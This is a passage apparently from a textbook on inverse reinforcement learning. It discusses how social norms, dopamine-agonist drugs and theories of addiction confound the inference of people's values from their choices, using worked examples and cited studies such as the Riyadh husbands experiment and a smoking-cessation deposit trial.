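| Wife had a job outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of support among neighbours | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in employment, which the study was too small to measure well. The husbands themselves reported every outcome after the first row. Some of the extra applications may have come from the job service, because more of the informed men had signed up for it.

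If beliefs about other men were holding husbands back, the information should have had little effect on those who had guessed too high. Their sign-up rate fell from 31% to 28%, a change that could easily be due to chance, while the rate among the rest rose from 21% to 34%. These results fit the prediction, but the difference between the two effects is not statistically significant.

Women also responded to this kind of information. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women were first told that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall job from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for it from 15% to about 26%. An observer who saw only the women who weren't told this would have overestimated how much women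 prefer to work at home.

In the husbands' experiment, the log-odds of signing up for the job service were −0.75 among men who were told what their neighbours thought and −1.18 among the others. An observer who left the norm out of the model would conclude that the informed men valued the service 0.43 units more than the others, relative to the gift card. But the researchers had assigned the men at random and told them nothing new about the service itself.

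Even among the informed men, two thirds took the card. A man can believe that women should be free to work and still have doubts about how it affects a family. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a seminar abstract, reports a survey of students at King Saud University that asked about both. The earlier pattern of underestimating support for women's work largely held among the students, but their answers about effects on the family followed a markedly different pattern. A single number for a husband's attitude to his wife's job therefore combines several opinions, and other people's views may distort some of them more than others.

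### A norm and an aversion can produce the same behaviour

A simple model of a demonstrator under a norm subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ c(s,a)

Here r is the demonstrator's own reward, c(s,a) measures how badly action a breaks the norm in state s, and λ is the weight given to violations in the current setting. If an observer leaves out the norm, they estimate r' and mistake it for r.

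Omar and Khalid are two imaginary husbands. Omar would like his wife to take an outside job and values it at 1, but he expects disapproval, which he values at −3. Khalid doesn't care what the neighbours think and values the job at −2. Both get a net reward of −2 from agreeing to the job, so under softmax choice with σ equal to 1 each agrees 12% of the time.

If the norm has the same force everywhere, observing the two men for longer or in new environments will not tell them apart, because r − λc is itself a reward function over states and actions. Amin and Singh's experiments fail for the same reason when a waiter is always present.

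An observer can tell Omar and Khalid apart in a setting where the norm is weaker. Suppose Omar learns that fewer men disapprove than he thought, and λ falls by half. The job is now worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to him and he agrees 38% of the time, while Khalid still agrees 12% of the time, so the observer can see that Omar was responding to the norm.

Working out Omar's own reward takes one more piece of information. Let u₁ and u₂ be the net rewards in the two settings, with norm weights λ₁ and λ₂. If r and c are the same in both, then

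r = u₂ + (u₂ − u₁) × λ₂/(λ₁ − λ₂)

For Omar this gives −0.5 + 1.5 × 1 = 1, which is correct. But the observer has to know by what fraction the weight fell. An observer who knows only that it fell can conclude that r is at least −0.5, since removing the rest of the penalty can only make the job more attractive. This isn't enough to tell whether Omar wants his wife to have the job.

The Riyadh figures have the same gap. A rough calculation can treat the 500 men as one demonstrator and assume that the penalty is proportional to the share of other men he believes are opposed. The correction lowered that share from 37% to 13%, which gives r = −0.52 for signing up rather than taking the card. If the correction instead removed half the penalty, r is −0.32. If it removed only a quarter, r is +0.53, and the typical man would have preferred the job service all along. All three values of r fit the two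 sign-up rates perfectly.

### When the norm is inside the person

The comparison also requires r to stay fixed while λ changes. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again after the correction, so some may have changed their minds. A man who learns that 87% of his neighbours don't object to women working may take this as evidence that there is nothing wrong with it.

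The researchers believe that perceived disapproval was the main mechanism. The estimated effect was the same among men who had supported women's work from the start, and it was larger among men whose beliefs changed more. The researchers found only a small, generally insignificant change in the men's beliefs about how many firms wanted to hire women. Among the 65 men who had opposed women's work, the estimated rise in sign-ups was about 11 percentage points from a base of 11%, but with so few men it could be chance. If the rise is real, these men may have been persuaded, or they may have remained opposed but cared a great deal about their image. Support among the other men could also have grown stronger without changing their yes-or-no answers.

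An internalised norm causes a different problem. People who have absorbed a norm feel guilty about breaking it even if nobody would disapprove. Let m be the weight of this guilt. The demonstrator then maximises

r(s,a) − (λ + m) c(s,a)

and an observer who could reduce λ all the way to zero would find r − mc. Suppose Omar grew up with the norm, and the guilt costs him another 3. Removing all outside disapproval raises his net reward from −5 to −2, which is what Khalid's has been throughout. Better information about the neighbours can't separate the two men any further, because Omar takes the guilt with him into every setting.

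The observer could look for a time before Omar absorbed the norm, but that was in his childhood, when his values were also still forming. A brother who grew up abroad might show what Omar would have been like without the norm, if the brothers otherwise want the same things. Both comparisons replace the missing observation with an assumption about r. They also leave open whether the guilt is an influence on Omar or one of his values.

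### Inferring rules when the reward is known

Sometimes the observer already knows what demonstrators are trying to achieve and wants to learn the rules they follow. Inverse constraint learning does this. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a rule as a set of state–action pairs that the demonstrator never enters, such as driving above a speed limit. The observer supplies a reward R and a model of the environment without the rules. The probability of a trajectory ξ that obeys a set of constraints C is

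P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

and a trajectory that breaks any of them has probability zero. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories that C still allows. A new constraint makes this sum smaller, so every remaining trajectory becomes more probable. The best constraint is the one that excludes the most behaviour the observer would have expected, without excluding anything the demonstrator did.

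Suppose an observer expects, based on a woman's reward, that she will cut across a lawn on 60% of her trips and go round it on the other 40%. In 20 recorded trips, she never crosses the lawn. If crossing is banned, each of those trips is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as probable as it would be without a ban, and the whole record is about 90 million times as probable.

Assuming that every other place she didn't happen to visit was banned would fit her behaviour even better, so the observer needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time until the next would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version that instead penalises large sets of constraints.

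Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 100 simulated journeys across a grid. It found the constraints that affected the journeys but missed a ban on a diagonal move away from the goal, which travellers would hardly ever have made. They then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. The method inferred that something was blocking the middle, but it also inferred three constraints that didn't exist.

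For the volunteers, the reward came from recordings of people crossing the floor without the obstacle, where λ is zero. No such recordings exist for the Saudi husbands, so an observer would have to assume a reward. If the observer assumed that husbands want a higher household income, every wife who stayed at home would count as evidence of a rule. The method would then attribute Khalid's behaviour to a constraint, although he is doing what he wants.

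Scobee and Sastry's method also requires demonstrations without any violations. It could not infer the ban on crossing the lawn if even one demonstration crossed it, or a norm against wives working outside the home when 4% of them do. This is a serious limitation for studying social norms, which people often break. Scobee and Sastry list relaxing this requirement as future work.

Malik and colleagues built on this approach in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020). According to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), their method uses a function φ(s,a) to score how permissible each action is. The algorithm alternates between finding a good policy under the current φ and adjusting φ to make the demonstrators' behaviour more probable relative to the other behaviour that φ allows. The observer no longer has to test candidate constraints one by one,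 but still needs to know the reward beforehand.

### Inferring rules from many people

Several people's behaviour can provide stronger evidence of a shared rule than one person's. Someone who stays out of an orchard may just dislike apples, but if people with different interests all stay out, a shared rule is more likely. Suppose 10% of people would stay out for private reasons if there were no rule, and 95% would stay out if there were one. Seeing five people stay out then multiplies the odds of a rule by (0.95/0.10)⁵, or about 77,000.

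Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, designed artificial agents that reason in this way. Each possible norm ν is a function that equals 1 if an agent's history breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with base reward R then maximises

R' = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(h)

where the sum runs over the possible norms, h is the agent's history, C(ν) is the cost the agent attaches to a violation, and P(ν) is the agent's current belief that the norm is in force. This is the earlier penalty with a belief in place of λ. The agents care about norms for their own sake, but only about norms they believe in. Correcting such a belief would change their behaviour, whereas Omar's guilt would survive the correction.

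The agents live in a simulated world where they eat apples and a river gradually gets polluted. Their norms include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watches three experienced agents and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each of 68 candidate norms, assuming that those agents choose their actions by softmax.

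After 300 steps with five norms in force, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some false norms overlapped with real ones, for example by setting a different pollution threshold. Others came from coincidences in the environment. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so newcomers never saw anyone moving around when it was more than 55% polluted, and they concluded that moving around at such times was forbidden. Newcomers also tended to miss a real obligation for farmers to pay their cleaner in apples, because the farmers often couldn't catch up with the cleaner to pay.

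The newcomer starts with a list of candidate norms, sees everything the others do, and predicts how they would pursue their own rewards with and without each norm. It also assumes that one set of norms applies to everybody and that the others already know it. These assumptions let it learn quickly, but they make it favour norms over shared tastes when explaining behaviour. If everyone finds the apples sour, five people will avoid the orchard without any rule. The factor of 77,000 holds only if people's private reasons for avoiding it are independent.

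In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, believing in a norm means believing that people comply with it, while Bursztyn and colleagues measured whether people approve. People may comply with a norm they don't approve of. A newcomer in the model who saw that few Saudi wives worked outside the home might infer a prohibition and start complying with it, which would give the next newcomer more evidence for it. The newcomer could be badly wrong about what people want despite being right about what they do. Men who rarely discuss the subject may be in much the same position. In a further survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, men underestimated support by an average of 40 percentage points if they said their friends and relatives discussed it very rarely, compared with 4 points if they said very often.

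### Courtesy in traffic

Researchers on automated driving have a more specific version of the problem, because drivers differ in how much they give way to others. Many of them describe this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology that represents the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes as an angle α. In its usual form,

r = cos(α) × own outcome + sin(α) × other people's outcome

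At 0° a driver cares only about their own progress, and at 45° they care equally about their own and others' progress. Some researchers feed the angle into a planner, while others estimate it for each driver together with the rest of the reward.

An observer who estimates a driver's angle can still confuse concern for others with obedience to a norm. Suppose a driver loses 2 units by giving way and another driver gains 3. To a driver at 45°, giving way is worth 0.71 × (−2 + 3) = 0.71. To a driver at 0° who would feel 2.7 units of embarrassment at not giving way, it is worth 2.7 − 2 = 0.7. Both give way 67% of the time when σ is 1. If the other driver's gain rises to 6, the driver at 45° gives way 94% of the time and the embarrassed driver still 67%, provided that the embarrassment doesn't depend on the other driver's gain. When the observer can't vary the norm, varying how much other people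 gain or lose can therefore help separate the two motives.

A single reward inferred from a dataset that mixes cautious and aggressive drivers may average the two styles or settle arbitrarily on one. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, instead defines one reward for a car's own progress and another for its effect on neighbouring cars, and the designer chooses the balance between them. A penalty pulls the inferred reward towards that balance, while the system still learns from the recordings how to handle a car.

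The designer has to specify both parts of the reward and the target balance in advance. The balance is a decision about how the car should behave, so it provides no evidence about what the recorded drivers value. Koev presents setting the balance in advance as an advantage for accountability, since a regulator can inspect a deliberately chosen number. That seems right for certifying a car, but it doesn't help infer the drivers' values.

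### Whether to remove norms

An observer who wants to know what Omar values should separate the norm from his reward. A machine that works among people needs to learn their norms as well as their values. A cleaning robot that learned only what its owner values in a clean house might enter the bathroom while somebody was using it.

Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2017 that inverse reinforcement learning could not represent norms adequately, partly because norms depend on time and on what somebody would or should have done in other circumstances. They favoured a hybrid system that combines learning with explicit norms.

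For example, whether a customer may walk past a shopkeeper depends on whether he owes the shopkeeper money. A reward over present positions and actions can't express this. The designer can solve the problem by adding the debt to the state, just as adding the key would have fixed the grid with the locked chest, but then has to know in advance which parts of the past matter. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoid the restriction to the present by defining norms over whole histories, although they still have to supply the list of candidate norms.

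Bans on things nobody wants to do are harder to infer with any method that relies on behaviour, because people would act the same way without them. The ban on the diagonal move in Scobee and Sastry's grid is an example. Such a ban could matter a great deal for a machine with different abilities or incentives. People could tell the machine about it, which is a reason to state at least some norms explicitly.

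Others want machines to learn norms from demonstrations because writing a reward for every norm by hand is impractical. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, compare this to a child learning from well-behaved adults. In their model, the task has one reward function and each norm has another, and the context determines how much weight each receives:

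R(s,c) = Σ φ_k(s,c) R_k(s)

Here c is the context, R₀ is the reward for the task, the other R_k belong to the norms, and the weights φ_k add up to 1. In one simulation, a waiter on his way to the kitchen has to serve guests who want a drink and avoid disturbing the others. With ten guests who each either want a drink or don't, there are 1,024 contexts, but the number of reward functions grows only in proportion to the number of guests.

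Keeping the rewards separate partly answers the objection, because norms are no longer merged into a single score. But the task reward may still contain norms, since a norm that applies equally in every recorded context could be part of R₀ without affecting the fit. The approach also requires the observer to record the context, and the demonstrators to comply with the norms without changing the context by their actions.

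A machine may also need to understand why a rule exists, not only when people follow it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles. The sign may no longer matter once the emergency is over, but a machine that had learned only a fixed penalty for entering the road would still avoid it. The paper argues that machines should be able to fall back on reasoning about what the people affected would agree to.

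*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule silly if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. Dress codes and greeting rituals are typical examples. An observer who separated norms from values would find that people place almost no value on the behaviour such a rule prescribes, and might conclude that a machine can ignore the rule.

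Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such rules help people learn whether a group enforces its rules. Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether a town punishes 90% of violations or only 30%. Thefts are rare, and seeing one punished only triples the odds of strict enforcement. If the town also has a dress code, the newcomer might see ten violations in a week. If nine draw a rebuke, the odds of strict enforcement rise by a factor of about 2,800. As long as the town enforces both rules equally, the newcomer also learns whether theft is likely to go unpunished, without waiting for more thefts.

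*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes the earlier computational result and extends the idea to learning agents. Simulated groups with silly rules kept their members better after a shock to confidence in enforcement, if the rules were easy enough to follow. This is a reason for a machine to represent such rules even when nobody values what they require. The evidence comes from simulations, so it does not establish that any particular dress code is useful. Many of the norms that emerged among Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents were also silly, which the researchers attribute to the agents' built-in reluctance to break any norm they believe in.

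Silly rules can also help researchers test whether a machine learns norms. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes 48 arbitrary rules for language models, such as writing more than 400 words, that the models must infer from a community's interactions. Because the rules are unlikely to appear in the training data, compliance is evidence that a model learned them from the community. Most human behaviour doesn't allow such a clean test, because it is hard to tell whether a model learned a familiar norm from the community or had already absorbed it in training.

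The norm against women working outside the home did harm, and most of the men who upheld it disagreed with it in private. A machine that learned to comply with the norm would have helped to keep it in place. A machine that corrected for the norm's influence and acted only on Omar's inferred reward might sign his wife up for a job without warning him that some neighbours really do object. It would also have inferred what to do from Omar alone, even though his wife would be the one doing the job.

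## Medicines and addictive drugs that change what people pursue

A drug can change how strongly an action attracts a person. Some of the clearest cases come from treatments for Parkinson's disease, which destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in both movement and the pursuit of rewards. Doctors treat the disease with levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) explains that these treatments act on the brain's reward pathways as well as on movement. Some patients on agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call an impulse control disorder. An observer who doesn't know about the prescription would infer that a patient who gambles compulsively values gambling.

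### Gambling on and off the drug

According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, most of the early evidence came from case reports and small samples, and pointed especially to the agonists ropinirole and pramipexole. Case reports of people who began to gamble after starting a drug can't show how common this is, because they leave out the patients who took the drug and never gambled.

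Daniel Weintraub and colleagues provided such a count in the DOMINION study, published in 2010. They interviewed 3,090 patients, selected at random during visits to specialist clinics in the United States and Canada. A drug manufacturer supported the work. MDedge reported these figures from a congress before publication:

| Current disorder | Patients on an agonist | Patients not on an agonist | Odds ratio |
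|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% | 2.72 |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.15 |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.59 |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.53 |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.34 |

The natural logarithm of 2.72 is about 1, so if having a disorder were a softmax choice with σ equal to 1, the agonist would look like an extra reward of 1 unit for every patient. That average probably doesn't describe any individual patient, since 83% of the patients on agonists had no disorder. The same figures would arise if the drug caused a disorder in about 11% of the patients who would otherwise not have one and had no effect on the rest.

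The French study *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017) followed 411 patients in the first years of Parkinson's disease for up to five years (patient count from MDedge, *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought*). Almost half had developed an impulse control disorder by the end. This share is much higher than in DOMINION partly because it includes everyone who developed a disorder at any point, while DOMINION counted only current ones. The disorders were associated with both the dose and the duration of agonist treatment, but not significantly with levodopa.

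The disorders remained more common in patients whose dose was lowered, even by more than half, than in patients who had never taken an agonist. Among patients who stopped completely, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though this doesn't prove that it had disappeared. A European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, also found that most of these behaviours were more common in people taking agonists than in people who had stopped.

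These results come close to a natural experiment, because the treatment changes while the person stays the same. But doctors don't prescribe agonists at random. If doctors prescribe them more often to younger patients, and younger people gamble more anyway, comparing patients on and off the drug will exaggerate its effect.

Doctors' later decisions can hide part of the effect. Suppose 100 patients start an agonist and 10 begin to gamble because of it. Doctors take 6 of those 10 off the drug, and the 6 stop gambling. A survey of the 94 patients still on the drug would then find 4 gamblers, or about 4%, although the drug affected 10% of those who started it. Following each patient over time avoids this mistake, but other things may change along with the prescription. For example, a wife who persuades her husband to stop taking the drug may also take away his bank card, which could itself reduce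 his gambling.

Patients also differ in vulnerability. In a case-control study, which compares people with and without a disorder, Garrett and Bazaco found that an earlier mental health diagnosis multiplied the odds of an impulse control disorder by 12, and exposure to an agonist by 2.3. Some of the larger figure may arise because doctors are more likely to notice gambling in patients they already see about their mental health.

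Some patients would also have had such problems without the drug. A review, *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients*, describes a sample of 103 untreated patients in which 17.5% screened positive for at least one disorder, about the same rate as in healthy people. None of the 103 met the full diagnostic criteria, and screening questionnaires pick up milder problems than diagnostic interviews do, so the similarity to DOMINION's 17% doesn't show that agonists are harmless.

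Despite these limits, the link with dose and the improvement after stopping make it likely that agonists cause many of the disorders.

### A hidden switch between two reward functions

A simple model of an affected patient has a switch z, which is 1 when he is taking the drug and 0 when he isn't. His reward function is r₁(s,a) on the drug and r₀(s,a) off it. Suppose that, compared with staying at home, gambling is worth −2 to him off the drug and +2 on it, and σ is 1. He then gambles on 12% of days off the drug and 88% of days on it, but an observer who doesn't know about the switch sees only a mixture of the two patterns.

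| Share of the record on the drug | Days on which he gambles | Reward the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | −2 |
| 20% | 27% | −0.99 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 73% | +0.99 |
| 100% | 88% | +2 |

If half the record comes from each state, the observer infers a reward of 0. This would mean the man doesn't care whether he gambles, which is false in both states. The estimate also depends on which months the observer watched, so two observers of the same man could disagree about whether he likes gambling.

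The arithmetic is the same as for the diner whose tipping rose and fell with her mood. But a prescription lasts much longer than a mood, so repeated observations can reveal the change in behaviour, as they could with chronic low blood pressure. A truly indifferent man would do the same thing on two successive days 50% of the time, while this patient does so 79% of the time if his medication is the same on both days. That difference doesn't prove the drug is the cause, because a divorce or a new casino could also produce it.

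An observer who records the prescription can identify the reward of gambling, relative to staying at home, both on and off the drug. The observer can also predict what the man will do if his doctor stops the drug, provided nothing else changes. But the observer still can't tell which of the two reward functions reflects his values, because the numbers would be the same if −2 came from an illness and +2 from its cure.

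The drug may instead have left his reward function unchanged. Suppose each bet gives him an even chance of winning 8 or losing 12. The average is 4 − 6 = −2, so he should stay at home. If the drug makes him give losses only a third of their proper weight, the bet seems to be worth 4 − 2 = +2. He gambles as often as in the table, but the drug has changed his planner, not how much he values wins and losses. Varying the stakes would help separate the two explanations. If he had a chance to win 8 and nothing to lose, the drug would make no difference to him if it only made him neglect losses, but it would still make the bet more attractive if it had made him love gambling itself.

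### Whether to trust the sober state

An obvious way to choose between the two reward functions is to trust the one that describes the person when sober. This gives a plausible answer for the gambler, who prefers to stay at home when he isn't taking the agonist.

Suppose a woman recovering from heroin addiction takes naltrexone, a medicine that blocks certain brain receptors and weakens the high from heroin. Using heroin is worth +2 to her without the medicine and −2 with it. Her behaviour has the same form as the gambler's, except that the medicine has the opposite effect. An observer who trusted the unmedicated state in both cases would conclude that she values heroin.

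The observer needs some way to decide which substances cloud judgement, and can't work this out from the record of choices. A defender of the rule could reply that heroin, not naltrexone, clouds her judgement, but the observer can't simply exempt medicines, because the gambler's agonist is a medicine too.

Not all medicines for addiction change what people want. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) describes methadone, which produces a mild, lasting high and reduces the effect of heroin, and disulfiram, which interferes with the way the liver processes alcohol. Anyone who drinks after taking disulfiram feels very unwell. Disulfiram therefore changes the consequences of drinking without necessarily changing the desire to drink. If an observer left the pill out of the model, the drinker's abstinence would look like a dislike of alcohol.

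A woman's decision to take disulfiram in the morning is better evidence of what she wants than whether she drinks that evening. If nobody is forcing her, she is restricting her own later choices, like a dieter who books a table at a restaurant without desserts. This suggests trusting the preferences people show in whichever state they choose to be in.

That rule may give two answers for the gambler. While taking the agonist, he might choose to stay on it because he now enjoys the casino, and while off it he might choose to stay off. He could also want to keep taking it because it helps him walk, in which case his choice would be weak evidence of whether he values gambling. Giving priority to the state that came first would resolve his case, but it would wrongly favour the untreated state of a woman who has been depressed since childhood and starts seeing friends only after treatment.

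### Addiction as a rational plan

A smoker's craving comes partly from the cigarettes she has already smoked, unlike the Parkinson's patient's urge to gamble, which did not come from gambling. The smoker's own past choices therefore help produce the influence that an observer wants to remove.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that an addict may be carrying out a sensible plan. In their theory, the more a person has used a drug, the more they gain from using it now rather than abstaining, and they take this into account from the start. An observer can treat past consumption as part of the state and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

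Suppose a cigarette gives a new smoker 5 units of reward and abstaining gives 0. Once she is hooked, a cigarette gives her only 1, and a day without one gives her −6. Smoking makes her hooked the next day, and one day without smoking ends the addiction. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, smoking every day is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 to a new smoker, so she starts. Once hooked, she gets 10 if she continues and −6 if she quits for good, so she continues. On this account she has made no mistake, although she enjoys each cigarette much less than she used to.

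### Addiction as a series of mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, start from the premises that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that experience with drugs makes them sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that they understand this weakness and try to manage it. A cue, such as a bar or the smell of smoke, can put the person into a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. In the "cold" mode, she considers all her options and their consequences, including the risk of entering the hot mode later.

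Let s measure how addicted she is. It rises by one step when she uses the drug and falls by one when she doesn't. Her baseline well-being is u, the immediate benefit of the drug is b, and p is the probability that a cue triggers the hot mode. All three can depend on s. In the cold mode, her two main options are worth

use deliberately: u + b + γV(s+1)

try to abstain: u + pb + γ[pV(s+1) + (1−p)V(s−1)]

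Her attempts to abstain fail with probability p. Subtracting one line from the other shows that she deliberately uses the drug if b is at least γ[V(s−1) − V(s+1)], the discounted loss from becoming more addicted instead of less. She can also avoid cues, which lowers p, or enter rehabilitation, which prevents her from using it for a while.

This theory allows that some heavy users are not mistaken. Bernheim and Rangel prove in an appendix that continual use is the best plan for someone prone to cue-triggered mistakes if and only if it would also be the best plan for that person without those mistakes. The mistakes make people worse off if they would otherwise choose to abstain.

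### What separates the two theories

*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), an earlier working paper, compares theories of addiction against eight patterns in how people use drugs. This table lists the patterns that best distinguish rational addiction from cue-triggered mistakes.

| Observation | Rational addiction | Cue-triggered mistakes |
|---|---|---|
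| People use less when prices rise, or when they expect a rise | Explains it | Explains it |
| Familiar places set off cravings | Explains it if cues raise the reward of using | Explains it |
| People keep using as the pleasure fades | Explains it if abstaining becomes worse still | Explains it |
| People resolve to quit whatever happens, then relapse | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| People take disulfiram | Does not explain it | Explains it |
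| Reminders of known harms reduce use | Does not explain it | Explains it |

Bernheim and Rangel treat fading pleasure as evidence against rational addiction. This evidence is weak because the pleasure of a drug can fall while the advantage of taking it over abstaining rises. For the hooked smoker, the pleasure of a cigarette fell from 5 to 1, but the advantage of smoking over abstaining rose from 5 to 7.

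Failed attempts to quit are stronger evidence. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 41% stopped for at least a day to try, but only 4.7% managed more than three months. A rational smoker can abandon a plan to quit if she learns something new, such as that withdrawal is worse than she expected, but this is a poor explanation for somebody who has tried many times. Still, saying that one wants to quit takes no effort, and some of the 70% may have meant only that they wished quitting were easier.

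People's use of disulfiram is the hardest observation for the theory of rational addiction to explain. The pill makes a future option, drinking, worse, which a rational person would never want. She might enter a clinic to escape the places that give her cravings, but she would prefer one that also supplied the addictive drug on request. But the use of disulfiram doesn't establish that cues cause mistakes, because Beth, who took the long way round the doughnut shop because she expected to give in, would have the same reason to take such a pill.

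Some of the evidence for cues comes from American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War. They relapsed much less often than other young male addicts, and Bernheim and Rangel suggest this was because the soldiers met fewer reminders of past drug use at home. This is plausible, but the soldiers may also have started using drugs for different reasons than other addicts.

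Economists can combine parts of the two theories. *Digital Addiction*, a study of smartphone use, defines addiction as habit formation together with self-control problems.

### How much the drug seems to be worth

The inferred value of a drug depends heavily on the choice of theory. Suppose a person smokes on 90% of days. Bernheim and Rangel's smoker makes no random errors in the cold mode, but to compare the theories, suppose that she chooses by softmax in that mode, with σ = 1. If hot modes, in which she always smokes, occur on a share p of days, she smokes on (0.9 − p)/(1 − p) of the remaining days. The value of smoking here includes its future consequences.

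| Share of days in the hot mode | Share of cold days on which she smokes | Inferred value of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | +2.20 |
| 50% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 88% | 17% | −1.61 |

An observer who assumes rational addiction uses the first row. The record is consistent with any p up to 90%, and the inferred value falls without bound as p approaches 90%. The observer can therefore conclude from her smoking only that the value is at most 2.20.

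Observing her away from all cues would reveal p only if cues do not change the reward of smoking. Suppose she smokes on half of her days at a remote cottage. If the reward is the same at home, her cold-mode value of smoking is 0 in both places, and cues must trigger the hot mode on 80% of days at home. David Laibson, however, extended rational addiction to include cues that raise the reward of using a drug. On that theory, smoking is worth 0 at the cottage and genuinely worth more at home. Her choices fit either account. The difference matters to anyone trying to help her, because preventing her from smoking at home does her good if cues lead her to smoke by mistake, but not if they genuinely make smoking more rewarding.

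Bernheim and Rangel look beyond choices to evidence from neuroscience. The experiments they review suggest that dopamine has more to do with learning and wanting than with pleasure. Dopamine surges before an expected reward instead of during it, and unpleasant events can release it too. Rats whose dopamine system no longer works properly still react normally to sweet and bitter tastes. If wanting and liking can separate, an addict may pursue a drug more and more without enjoying it more. The same may be true of a gambler on a dopamine agonist.

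This evidence supports the claim that cravings can mislead people, but it doesn't show how often they misled a particular smoker. Wanting something without enjoying it isn't always a mistake, since people also pursue things for reasons other than pleasure. An observer still has to decide which choices to disregard, a question Bernheim and Rangel later addressed for choices in general.

### Betting money on quitting smoking

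If some smoking is a mistake, some smokers should be willing to put money at risk to prevent it. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested this with 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A bank offered 781 randomly chosen smokers an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Clients then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money of those who passed and gave the other clients' money to charity.

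Of the 781 smokers, 83 (11%) signed up. By the end, clients had saved an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income. Only 29 of the 83 passed the test.

The researchers also tried to give everyone in the study a surprise test after twelve months, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, where 9% to 15% passed. The ranges come from different ways of accounting for people who didn't take the test, and many of the estimates are only marginally significant. The comparison includes everyone who received the offer, whether or not they accepted it, so a stronger wish to quit among those who accepted can't explain the difference.

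The effect on the people who signed up is less certain. If the offer affected nobody else, a rise of 3.4 percentage points among everyone who received it would mean a rise of about 32 points among the 11% who accepted. But only 21 of the 83 people who accepted, or 25%, passed the twelve-month test. Either chance inflated the estimate or the offer also encouraged some smokers who turned it down, a possibility that Giné and colleagues raise.

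Signing up is some evidence that a smoker wants to quit. Of those who signed, 29% had said earlier that they wanted to stop now, compared with 16% of those who refused, and 74% expected to quit within six months, compared with 48%. Refusing is much weaker evidence that a smoker doesn't want to quit, because 72% of those who refused also wanted to stop at some point in their lives. Smokers who said they were so addicted that they needed help were no more likely to sign up than other smokers.

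Even smokers who sign up may have motives other than quitting. Most clients received weekly visits from a collector who took their deposits. About 12% of smokers accepted when the offer included this service and 4% when it didn't, but the bank made the two offers partly in different places, so the visits may not explain the whole difference. Clients may have found the visits convenient, or they may have wanted the pressure of facing the collector. One man explained years later that he had joined to save for his wife's cancer medicine.

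The clients had signed a contract to stop smoking, and those who failed the test lost an average of 277 pesos. An observer who ignored the contract and treated this loss as a price willingly paid for smoking would infer that these clients valued smoking more than people who paid only for their cigarettes did. The clients may have been too confident that they could stop, or they may have known the odds and judged the attempt worth the money.

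Another client's account suggests that the hot mode is too simple. She worked in a bar where customers and colleagues kept offering her cigarettes, and she refused them for as long as her savings were at risk. She started again soon after the one-year mark and now smokes about 20 a day. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person in the hot mode smokes whatever the consequences, so the deposit could have helped her only by stopping the bar from triggering the hot mode, perhaps by keeping her attention on the money. But she may have felt the full craving and decided each time that a cigarette wasn't worth losing her savings. If so, the cigarettes she accepted afterwards are better evidence of what smoking was worth to her, at least while she was in the bar.

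## Deployed systems that learn from clicks, routes and ratings
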